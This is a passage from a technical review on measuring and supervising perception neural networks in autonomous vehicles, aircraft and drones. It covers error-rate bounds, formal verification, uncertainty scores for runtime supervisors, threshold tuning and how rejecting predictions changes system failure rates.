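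For 10,000 images without an error, the bound is 0.0003. A camera that takes 20 images per second produces 72,000 in an hour, so a flawless test on 10,000 images is still compatible with about 22 errors an hour. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that. The network would have to get 216,000 independent images right to bring the bound down to one error an hour. A single error among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 34 errors an hour.

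Successive images from a car are highly correlated. At 20 images per second, 10,000 images cover just over eight minutes of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of weather. For a rough estimate, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assumed in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...* that little correlation remains after a car has travelled 10 metres. At 20 m/s, the car travels that far in half a second, or ten images. If the network gets all ten right or all ten wrong together, the 10,000 images count as only 1,000 independent observations. The bound on the error rate then rises to 0.003, which allows up to 216 wrong images an hour, in about 22 runs of ten.

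Consecutive errors are more dangerous than the same number of scattered errors. A majority vote over five images removes one wrong label but not ten in a row. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that a car following another vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as each gap in detection was short enough.

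Testers can reduce the correlation in their test set by drawing single images from many different drives, but the errors will still cluster when the car is on the road. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. A series of similar inputs may all trigger the same fault, a first failure may leave wrong values in memory, or conditions may steadily worsen. They found that assuming independence sometimes leads to cautious conclusions, but in other cases makes software look more reliable than the evidence justifies.

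Proving that a car is safer than a human driver takes far more data. Gottschalk and colleagues started from German traffic in 2019, which had one death per 250 million kilometres. At one image every 10 metres, that distance corresponds to 25 billion images. They multiplied this number by 3 to apply the rule of three, by 10 to meet a target of being ten times safer than people, and by 2 to reserve half of the acceptable risk for causes other than perception. Even in their most favourable case, the test would therefore need 1.5 trillion labelled images, all without a fatal error. Labelling them would have cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

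### Would larger models or more data remove the problem?

A larger or better-designed network can correct errors caused by a model too simple for its task, but it cannot recover information missing from the input. The same limit applies to language models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes their aleatoric uncertainty as variability that "no amount of further training could remove". As errors become rarer, they also become harder to measure. Confirming an error rate below one in a million takes 3 million independent, correctly labeled inputs without an error.

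Using several networks at once gives limited protection because they tend to be wrong on the same inputs. If two networks are each wrong on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01%. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different designs on separate data, for simple image-recognition tasks, and still found a correlation of close to 0.60 between their errors. With that correlation, both networks would be wrong on about 0.6% of inputs, 60 times as many. Errors were less correlated, but still not independent, when the networks received data from different simulated sensors.

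More data is the most direct remedy for epistemic uncertainty, provided it is the right data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. There are two types of input, A and B, and one hidden coin toss decides the correct label for every input of type B. All the training data is of type A, whose labels don't depend on the coin toss. After a billion examples of type A, a model still has only an even chance of being right about type B, but one labelled example of type B would reveal the correct label for all of them.

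The same reasoning applies to real conditions such as fog, although they vary too much for one example to be enough. Another million images from sunny roads may teach a network very little about fog. Young also shows that if type B makes up a small share of the data, the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. For conditions that occur in one image in a million, ordinary data collection starts to help only after about a million images. Developers can do better by seeking out those conditions, if they know what to look for. Estimates by situation, like those in *CUBICS*, can point them to known gaps but not to conditions that nobody has thought of.

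### What a verification proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. It can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. The field's latest annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), set 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. The paper still calls neural network verification "an open problem".

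A typical task is to prove that small changes to one image cannot change its label. Many tools first search for a counterexample, a changed image that gets a different label. If they find none, they calculate a guaranteed range for each value in the network, layer by layer. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label. If the ranges are too wide to complete the proof, some tools split the task into smaller parts and try again.

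The guarantee from verification can be very narrow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes tasks for two vision transformers, a type of network that recognizes images. The tasks allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Fog, rain or a new camera angle changes an image much more. The two networks classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof for one image gives no assurance that the network is right about the next. They are also tiny, with around 70,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2025 and 2026 competitions had 138 million, while some perception networks now have billions.

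Other proofs cover a whole range of situations. In one set of tasks, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. For the proof, a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then check the steering output for every position and heading within a range. The proof applies only to images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

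Some tools can even verify system-level properties. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, can analyze a network together with the vehicle it controls and prove, for example, that a car keeps a safe distance for a certain time. Such a proof depends on an accurate mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. For perception, the harder problem is specifying what the network should do. A person understands "detect every pedestrian", but a proof would need a mathematical definition of every image that contains a pedestrian.

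Even a correct proof may not exactly describe how the network behaves on the car's computer, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. For this reason, the competition's organizers tightened their rules for checking counterexamples in 2026. They acknowledge that when an output is extremely close to the limit, the verdict can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

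## How a supervisor accepts or rejects a single prediction

A supervisor accepts a prediction if its uncertainty score is below a threshold and blocks it otherwise. Developers have to choose the scoring method and the threshold before they know which errors the system will make.

### Scores from a single run

A classifier is a DNN that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "cyclist" or "car". Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive values that add up to 1:

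$$p_c = \frac{e^{v_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{v_j}}$$

Here *v*_c is the logit for class *c* and *N* is the number of classes. The class with the highest softmax value becomes the prediction. The simplest uncertainty score is the distance between that value and 1:

$$u = 1 - \max_c\, p_c$$

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) uses this supervisor as a baseline for more elaborate ones. Suppose a network processes an image of a figure at the roadside and outputs 0.70 for "cyclist", 0.20 for "pedestrian" and 0.10 for "car". The score is 0.30, so a supervisor with a threshold of 0.35 accepts the prediction.

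Softmax entropy takes all the values into account:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{N} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln *N*, when all *N* classes are equally probable. For the roadside figure, it is 0.80, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

Both scores use numbers the network has already produced, so they need almost no extra computation, but they tend to miss errors made with high confidence. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, examined a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Among its wrong predictions, 75% had a highest softmax value above 0.7, and 63% above 0.8. Softmax values also always add up to 1 across the classes the network was trained on, even if the picture shows something else. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024),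 in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that softmax only normalizes numbers and that its outputs need not be meaningful probabilities.

A supervisor needs scores that rank wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones, but the scores need not be accurate probabilities. For example, if most right predictions have confidence values above 0.99 and most wrong ones have values below 0.95, a threshold between the two separates them well, even though the values for the wrong ones are far too high.

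### Scores from repeated runs

Disagreement between several versions of a network is another sign of error. Aich and colleagues used both common ways of getting these versions, dropout and deep ensembles. Dropout switches off random parts of one network. Developers normally use it only during training, but they can leave it on and run the network repeatedly. A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, usually with the same design but different random starting values.

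Suppose five runs on the roadside figure give these softmax values:

| Run | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

"Cyclist" has the highest average and becomes the overall prediction. The *variation ratio* is the share of runs that favour a different class:

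$$VR = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

where *T* is the number of runs and *k* is the number that agree with the overall prediction. Here it is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40. *Predictive entropy* applies the entropy formula to the averages:

$$PE = -\sum_{c=1}^{N} \bar{p}_c \ln \bar{p}_c$$

It comes to 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the first run alone, because the other runs revealed doubt that the first did not show.

The two scores can indicate different levels of uncertainty. If all five runs gave 0.51 for "cyclist" and 0.49 for "pedestrian", the variation ratio would be 0, its minimum, but predictive entropy would be 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes.

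Repeated runs also work for a network that outputs a steering angle, where softmax does not apply. The prediction is the average angle, and the score is the variance of the angles.

Computation grows with the number of runs. At DAVE-2's 30 images per second, 20 runs per image would mean 600 network runs per second. Parallel hardware can shorten the delay but does not reduce the computation. An ensemble also requires developers to train and store every member, while dropout needs only one network.

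These scores miss errors that all the runs share, which are common even among separately trained networks, as Gottschalk and colleagues found.

### Distance from the training data

A supervisor can also measure how much an input differs from the training data. Comparing raw pixels would reveal little, because two pictures of the same car can differ in almost every pixel. Supervisors therefore usually compare the values in one of the network's inner layers, known as features. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe two common measures. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features *z* with the average features *μ*_c of each class and takes the smallest result:

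$$d(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, so a given difference counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. For example, if the only feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an input of 16 is three standard deviations from the mean and scores 3² = 9. The other measure is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example.

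The Mahalanobis distance needs one network run and a comparison with one average per class. The nearest-neighbour measure has to search stored training examples, which takes a lot of computation for large collections.

A distance score tends to miss errors on inputs that resemble the training data. For example, an ambiguous digit may lie close to many training images of both 1s and 4s. Weiss and colleagues tested 16 supervisors on ambiguous, invalid, out-of-distribution and adversarial images. The supervisors that were best at detecting ambiguity did worse on the other three kinds, and vice versa. Softmax-based scores did well on ambiguous images, which probably lie close to the boundary between the network's predicted classes.

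### SelfChecker: when inner layers contradict the output

A network sometimes has the right answer in an inner layer and then changes it to a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues built SelfChecker to detect such cases. In their example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 1. The values in the first of its three main layers resemble those for a 1, but the values in the next two resemble those for a 6.

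Before the network goes into use, SelfChecker records which layer values are typical of each class in the training data. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over each training example and adds the curves up, so the total is high for values that are common in a class and low for values that are rare. When a new image arrives, SelfChecker finds the class that best matches each layer's values. If most of the layers it consults match a different class from the one the network predicted, it raises an alarm.

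Some layers are misleading, so SelfChecker does not use all of them. For each class the network can predict, SelfChecker tests every combination of layers on validation data, which is labelled data not used in training, and selects the combination that best balances caught errors against false alarms.

SelfChecker can also suggest an answer of its own, using separately chosen layers and taking into account which classes the network tends to confuse. It cancels an alarm if the suggestion matches the network's original prediction, and raises one if the suggestion differs and there was no alarm. In one test with 100 classes, this extra check reduced false alarms from 13.4% to 7.1% of correct predictions, but the share of errors caught also fell, from 84.4% to 81.0%.

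On average across ten combinations of network and image dataset, SelfChecker caught 60.56% of wrong predictions (ranging from 42% to 84%) and raised false alarms on 2.04% of correct ones. SelfChecker balanced caught errors and false alarms better than three other supervisors, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare it with the plain softmax score. Their figures on confident errors therefore do not show that SelfChecker is better than a well-chosen softmax threshold.

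The suggested answers were less useful than the alarms. With ten classes, they raised accuracy by 0.14 percentage points on average. With 100 classes, they lowered it by 0.65 points, since replacing a prediction, unlike blocking it, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Xiao and colleagues found that suggestions helped when the validation set had more than 200 examples per class, but the 100-class set had only 100 per class.

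Checking an image took 35 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the 33 milliseconds between images at DAVE-2's frame rate. For two driving networks, the check took 63 and 68 milliseconds. Xiao and colleagues consider this acceptable for uses such as medical imaging but too slow for driving.

### Setting the threshold

With a lower uncertainty threshold, the supervisor rejects more wrong predictions but also more correct ones. Weiss and Tonella recommend setting the threshold based on the false-alarm rate the system can tolerate. Suppose a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 validation images right, and its developers allow false alarms on 1% of correct predictions. They rank the 9,000 correct predictions from most to least uncertain and set the threshold at the score of the 90th. The supervisor then rejects the first 90, along with every wrong prediction whose score is at least as high.

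Even a low false-alarm rate can mean many interruptions. If a car processes 20 images per second and nearly all its predictions are right, a rate of 1% would produce about 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. The rate also holds only under conditions like those in the validation data, so fog or a new camera can change it.

This method does not use the wrong predictions in the validation data at all. It may seem better to choose the threshold that best separates right predictions from wrong ones, for example by maximizing the F1 score. F1 combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are justified (precision):

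$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Weiss and Tonella reject this because it requires examples of the errors that the supervisor will face. Some of those errors will come from conditions that developers have never seen and may not resemble the errors they know, so a threshold tuned on blurred images, for example, may be wrong for snow.

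Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They tested 24 supervisors, each against nine threats: three collections of images from unknown classes, three changes to ordinary images (brightness, blur and coarser pixels) and three kinds of adversarial attack. For each combination of supervisor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

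- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat in the test
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

Tuning with F1 led to a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. This can happen when a tuning set contains mostly errors. If 80% of its predictions are wrong, a supervisor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Dang and colleagues therefore tried a version of F1 with a more balanced tuning set, and another measure called the g-mean:

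$$g = \sqrt{\text{share of errors caught} \times \text{share of correct predictions accepted}}$$

A supervisor that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set contained both ordinary images and examples of the threat used in the test. Developers can rarely tune this way, because if they had examples of the threat, they would normally train the network on them. Adding the other eight threats to prepare for an unknown one did not help because they were too varied. Some altered images barely affected the network, while others caused errors very different from those in the test. When the threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone with the g-mean worked best.

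This differs from Weiss and Tonella's advice because the g-mean accounts for the errors a network makes on ordinary images. Dang and colleagues also tested a common rule that fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. Tuning with the g-mean caught more errors and gave a better overall balance, but it also rejected more correct predictions. The g-mean gives equal weight to the two shares in its formula, which may not suit a particular product. A car that can tolerate very few interruptions still needs a limit on false alarms, even if its supervisor then misses more errors.

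### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Many researchers test supervisors by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, assuming that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting such inputs is the wrong goal. A supervisor that rejects predictions only because the input is unfamiliar will interrupt the system unnecessarily when the network is right, and will accept wrong predictions on familiar inputs.

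"Unfamiliar" also has no clear boundary. When Guérin and colleagues made a set of test images steadily brighter, the network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Someone has to decide where in this series the images become out-of-distribution. It is much clearer whether a prediction is wrong, and this is easy to check when the test images have labels.

The experiments used two networks and paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones. They first simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images came from unknown classes, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. When the images were altered or adversarial, it missed even more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

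The share of missed errors depends heavily on the mix of images. A network that is 93% accurate on familiar images and always wrong on unknown classes would make 10,700 errors on 10,000 images of each kind. The perfect detector would miss the 700 errors on familiar images, or 6.5% of the total. With only 1,000 images from unknown classes, it would miss 700 of 1,700 errors, or 41%. On a road where unfamiliar objects are rare, it could miss most of the errors.

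Guérin and colleagues then compared six real supervisors. The results depended on whether the task was to detect unfamiliar images or wrong predictions. One supervisor, Outside-the-Box, draws boundaries around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of wrong predictions but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. Developers who relied on the usual test, which measures detection of unfamiliar images, could therefore choose the wrong supervisor.

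The distinction also affects how developers build a supervisor. Networks make mistakes even on some of their own training images, and those images often have unusual features. When Guérin and colleagues excluded them before drawing the boundaries, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that developers may only need to check whether a supervisor flags artificially altered inputs as out-of-distribution. This check is much easier than measuring a network's accuracy on every plausible input, but it is the kind of substitute that Guérin and colleagues criticize. A supervisor can pass the check by rejecting altered images that the network classifies correctly.

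Unfamiliar inputs still matter. Guérin and colleagues want tests of error detection to include them, because a supervisor that works on familiar images may fail on others. Detecting them also helps a system choose its response. In the ultrasound example from Weiss and colleagues, the system should refuse to make any prediction if someone submits an image that is not an ultrasound scan, but it could still give the doctor a probability for an ambiguous scan. Xiao and colleagues suggest checking first for unfamiliar inputs and then for wrong predictions.

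### Which score works best?

Weiss and Tonella compared scores on four image tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), European traffic signs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They tested each on ordinary and on artificially corrupted images, with three allowed false-alarm rates. They then ranked the methods by a measure that combines accuracy on accepted inputs with the share of inputs accepted. The table gives average ranks for six of the 15 methods in the first three tasks, where 1 is best:

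| Method | Digits | Photographs | Traffic signs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single network, highest softmax** | 4.67 | 9.83 | 4.17 | 6.22 |
| **Single network, softmax entropy** | 5.67 | 9.67 | 4.67 | 6.67 |
| **Dropout, variation ratio** | 6.00 | 6.50 | 9.50 | 7.33 |
| **Dropout, predictive entropy** | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.58 | 7.19 |
| **Ensemble, variation ratio** | 3.83 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.83 |
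| **Ensemble, predictive entropy** | 9.83 | 1.83 | 6.58 | 6.08 |

No score was best in every case. Weiss and Tonella consider ensembles the best choice overall, partly because they often make fewer errors even without a supervisor. A single network with a softmax score did slightly better than dropout on average, with a fraction of the computation. Weiss and Tonella could not test ensembles on ImageNet because they used pretrained networks for it.

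The variation ratio's lead may come partly from a looser threshold, since the ranking rewards a high acceptance rate. With five runs, the ratio can take only a few values, and even with 50 it cannot always match the desired false-alarm rate. At an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, the ensemble's variation ratio accepted 95% of ordinary digits, while the other ensemble scores accepted 88%. The predictions it accepted were also slightly less accurate.

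Using more than about 20 runs or ensemble members usually brought little further improvement. The variation ratio was the exception, because more runs give it more possible values and allow a more precise threshold.

Improving the network can help a supervisor as much as improving the score it uses. Henriksson and colleagues measured supervisors by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With the softmax score, AUROC was 0.81 on a network with 86% accuracy and 0.87 on another with 95%. Replacing softmax with the more elaborate OpenMax method changed AUROC by less than 0.03 on any one network and did not always raise it.

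Recent work has not produced a clear successor to softmax for detecting errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that elaborate scores rarely outperform softmax-based ones at this task. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested several scores on a network with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The highest softmax value and entropy each separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for distance from the average of the predicted class. Combining all three gave 0.88. Gogulapati used only one network and ordinary test images, so the experiment does not settle how the scores compare in new conditions.

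Ensembles have kept their advantage on harder tasks. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) examined whether a separately trained error predictor could rank predictions better than a network's own confidence. The predictor could add almost nothing on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it could improve considerably on a single network's softmax score. Across the tests, only an ensemble of five networks consistently left the predictor little to improve.

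Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, let users change the list of classes. The model compares a picture with a short written description of each class and applies softmax to the similarities. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the highest softmax value the most commonly used confidence estimate for these models too. It has the same weakness as in other classifiers, because the softmax values add up to 1 even if none of the descriptions fits the picture.

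Heng and Soh tested supervisors on vision-language models such as CLIP, as well as on ordinary classifiers. They focused on images that look different from the training data but show the same classes, such as paintings of cats instead of photographs. In theory, the best score for an input *x* is a ratio:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)}$$

The top of the fraction measures how common such an input is among those the network gets right, and the bottom measures how common it is among those the network gets wrong. A high ratio is a reason to accept the prediction. Highest softmax would be an ideal score if its values were accurate, so that predictions with a value of 0.8 were right 80% of the time, but in practice they often aren't. Heng and Soh generally got better results with the difference between the two highest logits, which is less sensitive to overconfidence.

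Heng and Soh also changed the distance scores to follow this ratio. Their score measures whether an input is closer to training images the network classified correctly or to those it misclassified, which Guérin and colleagues had discarded. They report that their methods, which include combinations of distance and logits, consistently beat existing scores on images that differ from the training data. But in Gogulapati's test, adding distance made the supervisor worse. Heng and Soh's distance score uses more information, and distance is more likely to help when images differ from the training data.

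The best score therefore depends on the network and the conditions it will run in. Weiss and Tonella advise developers to compare several scores on the actual system. Once the repeated runs are done, this takes little extra computation, because all the scores for a given method can use the same outputs.

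## What supervision does to the failure rates

Developers can compare scores on their own system to find the supervisor that best separates right predictions from wrong ones, but these scores don't show whether it will make the system fail less often. The system's failure rate also depends on how much harm the blocked predictions would have done and how safely the system behaves without them.

### When rejecting a prediction helps

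A system with a supervisor can fail in three ways:

- The supervisor accepts a misprediction, which does harm.
- The supervisor rejects a prediction, and the system's response to the rejection fails.
- The supervisor accepts a correct prediction, but the system fails anyway, for example because of a planning fault.

Let *a* be the acceptance rate, the share of predictions that the supervisor lets through, and let *s* be the supervised accuracy, the network's accuracy on accepted inputs only. The chance of a system failure is *h* after the system uses a wrong prediction and *b* after it uses a right one. The response to a rejection fails with probability *r*, which depends on the healing policy. The failure rate per prediction is then

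$$F = a(1-s)\,h + (1-a)\,r + a\,s\,b$$

Without the supervisor, the system would also have used the rejected predictions. If *p* is the share of rejections that were real errors, the failure rate would have been

$$F_0 = a(1-s)\,h + (1-a)\,[\,p\,h + (1-p)\,b\,] + a\,s\,b$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the rejected predictions:

$$F_0 - F = (1-a)\,[\,p\,h + (1-p)\,b - r\,]$$

Supervision therefore lowers the failure rate only if

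$$p\,h + (1-p)\,b > r$$

The left side is the average risk of using a rejected prediction, and the right side is the risk of doing without it. Suppose half the rejected predictions are wrong, and a wrong prediction causes a failure 10% of the time and a right one 0.1% of the time. Using a rejected prediction then causes a failure about 5% of the time. Each rejection lowers the chance of a failure by about 4 percentage points if the response to it fails in 1% of cases, but raises it by about 3 points if the response fails in 8%.

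These formulas assume that *h* and *b* are the same for accepted and rejected predictions, so that developers can measure both before they add a supervisor. The formulas also treat each prediction as a separate event. In a moving car, a supervisor may reject a command that would have corrected an earlier mistake, so frequent false alarms can make the errors that get through more dangerous. Errors also tend to cluster in successive images, so short stretches of driving can be a better unit to count than single images.

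### A worked example with corrupted digits

A supervisor can usually raise supervised accuracy by rejecting more inputs, so Weiss and Tonella want researchers to report it together with the acceptance rate. They combine the two in the S₁ score, their harmonic mean:

$$S_1 = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{a}} = \frac{2\,a\,s}{a + s}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either value is low. For example, a supervisor that accepts only 1% of inputs has an S₁ of 0.02, even if the predictions for all of those inputs are correct.

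One of their tests used artificially corrupted images of handwritten digits. The network alone was right on 76% of them. With a supervisor based on the highest softmax value, supervised accuracy was 96% and the acceptance rate 49%, which gives an S₁ of 0.65. For 1,000 images, these percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 470 | 290 | 760 |
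| **Wrong** | 20 | 220 | 240 |
| **Total** | 490 | 510 | 1,000 |

The supervisor blocked 220 of the 240 errors, but it also blocked 38% of the correct predictions (290), although Weiss and Tonella had set the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate on ordinary digits.

Real errors made up 43% of the rejections. Suppose this network were part of a system where a wrong digit causes a failure 10% of the time and a right digit never does (*h* = 0.1, *b* = 0). The supervisor then helps only if the response to a rejection fails less than 4.3% of the time. Without a supervisor, the system would fail 24 times per 1,000 images. With one, accepted errors would cause 2 failures, and each failed response to a rejection would add another. If 1% of responses fail, the total is about 7. If 10% fail, it is 53, more than twice as many as without a supervisor.

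The assumption about *h* matters here. If the 20 accepted errors were unusually dangerous and caused a failure half the time, they would account for 10 of the 24 failures. The 220 blocked errors would then have caused only 14, and the response would have to fail in less than 2.8% of cases. The blocked errors could instead be the more dangerous ones. Aich and colleagues' driving experiments suggest that harmful errors cluster where a network is uncertain, and a supervisor that blocks those errors would not need as reliable a response.

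### Is a supervisor "always effective"?

Weiss and Tonella advise developers to use a supervisor because "it is always effective". They base this on tests in which supervised accuracy was always at least as high as the network's own accuracy, and usually much higher. On the corrupted digits, they say, a system without a supervisor would make six times as many faulty predictions. That figure compares an error rate of 24% with one of 4%, and it leaves out what happens after the 510 rejections.

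The same calculation gives different limits on *r* for the other tests. The table uses the softmax supervisor and the threshold intended to give 10% false alarms, again with *h* = 0.1 and *b* = 0. The counts are approximate because the published rates have only two decimals.

| Per 1,000 images | Errors blocked | Errors accepted | Correct predictions blocked | Highest useful *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
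| **Ordinary digits** | 30 | under 5 | 90 | 2.5% |
| **Corrupted digits** | 220 | 20 | 290 | 4.3% |
| **Ordinary photographs (CIFAR-10)** | 90 | 90 | 80 | 5% |
| **Corrupted traffic signs** | 200 | 20 | 100 | 7% |
| **Corrupted ImageNet photographs** | 365 | 135 | 95 | 8% |

A supervisor can reduce failures under some conditions and increase them under others. Suppose the response to a rejection fails 4% of the time. On corrupted digits, the supervisor lowers the number of failures per 1,000 images from 24 to about 22. On ordinary digits, the network alone would cause 3 failures, but the 120 rejections would cause nearly 5. The supervisor increases failures on ordinary digits because most of the predictions it blocks are correct.

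The table is also relevant to Weiss and Tonella's claim that mispredictions "do not propagate" to the system level. The supervisor accepted about half the errors on CIFAR-10, and a quarter of the accepted predictions on corrupted ImageNet photographs were still wrong.

Developers can also choose a looser threshold. With the threshold for 1% false alarms, the supervisor accepted 82% of the corrupted digits, with a supervised accuracy of 85%. It rejected 180 images per 1,000 and let 123 errors through. The better choice depends on *r*:

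| Response fails in | Failures without supervisor | With loose threshold | With strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0% of rejections** | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| **1%** | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| **3%** | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| **5%** | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| **10%** | 24 | 30 | 53 |

Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one adds 330 rejections, about 31% of which are real errors. Those extra rejections are worthwhile only if *r* is below 3.1%, even though the loose threshold is useful for *r* up to 6.5%.

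S₁ cannot determine this choice because it does not include *r* or *h*. It is 0.65 for the strict threshold, 0.83 for the loose one, and 0.86 for the network without a supervisor, which accepts everything. Using no supervisor therefore scores best, even for a system whose response to rejections never fails.

Weiss and Tonella also define a version with an adjustable weight β, where values below 1 make supervised accuracy count more. At β = 0.25, the order reverses, with scores of 0.91 for the strict threshold, 0.85 for the loose one and 0.77 for no supervisor. To choose β well, developers would need to know how harmful rejections and errors are in their own system.

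### Measuring safety and availability separately

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, keep safety apart from the system's ability to do its job. They give everything that follows a prediction a safety score *S* and a mission score *M*. A collision lowers the safety score, for example, and a car that stands still earns no mission score. They then compare a supervised network with the same network alone and with a perfect network, averaging over all inputs:

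$$\text{Safety gain} = \text{average}\,(S_{\text{supervised}} - S_{\text{alone}})$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \text{average}\,(S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{supervised}})$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \text{average}\,(M_{\text{alone}} - M_{\text{supervised}})$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the network without a supervisor.

These measures are simplest to use when every misprediction is treated as equally dangerous and every rejection as safe. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs on which the supervisor blocks an error, residual hazard is the share on which it accepts an error, and availability cost is the share on which it blocks a correct prediction. For the corrupted digits, safety gain is 0.22, residual hazard is 0.02 and availability cost is 0.29.

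Guerin and colleagues compared this simple method with scores based on what the system did. In the CARLA simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a moving car. The car braked if a network detected a pedestrian in a critical area ahead. The supervisor also stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detections changed implausibly from one image to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and missing pixels.

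| Basis of the scores | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection errors** | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| **Accidents and driving time** | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The supervisor blocked about three quarters of the errors when measured by the first method, and lost few images to false alarms. It prevented only half the accidents when measured by the second, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The first method counts a false alarm as one lost image, but in this simulation any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose less time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes braking look more effective than it would be on a road.

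In a test of emergency drone landings, false alarms could do direct harm. A network labelled each part of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and selected possible landing areas. The supervisor re-examined those areas at higher resolution and rejected any that seemed to contain a road or building. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was.

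The supervisor had a safety gain of 0.81 when judged by its ability to reject dangerous areas, but only 0.11 when judged by where the drone landed. The latter gain was negative in some cases because the supervisor had rejected a good landing area when no other safe one was available. In those cases, *r* was higher than the risk of using the rejected prediction.

### Finding a runway

Dario and colleagues used the same three measures in 2026 for their aircraft system. They tested its runway detector, a small network called YOLOv5-n, on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. They counted a prediction as wrong if the network missed the runway or marked its position too inaccurately. The network was wrong on about 20% of the images.

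| Check | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| **Landing conditions** | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| **Image properties** | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| **Values inside the network** | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| **All three** | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

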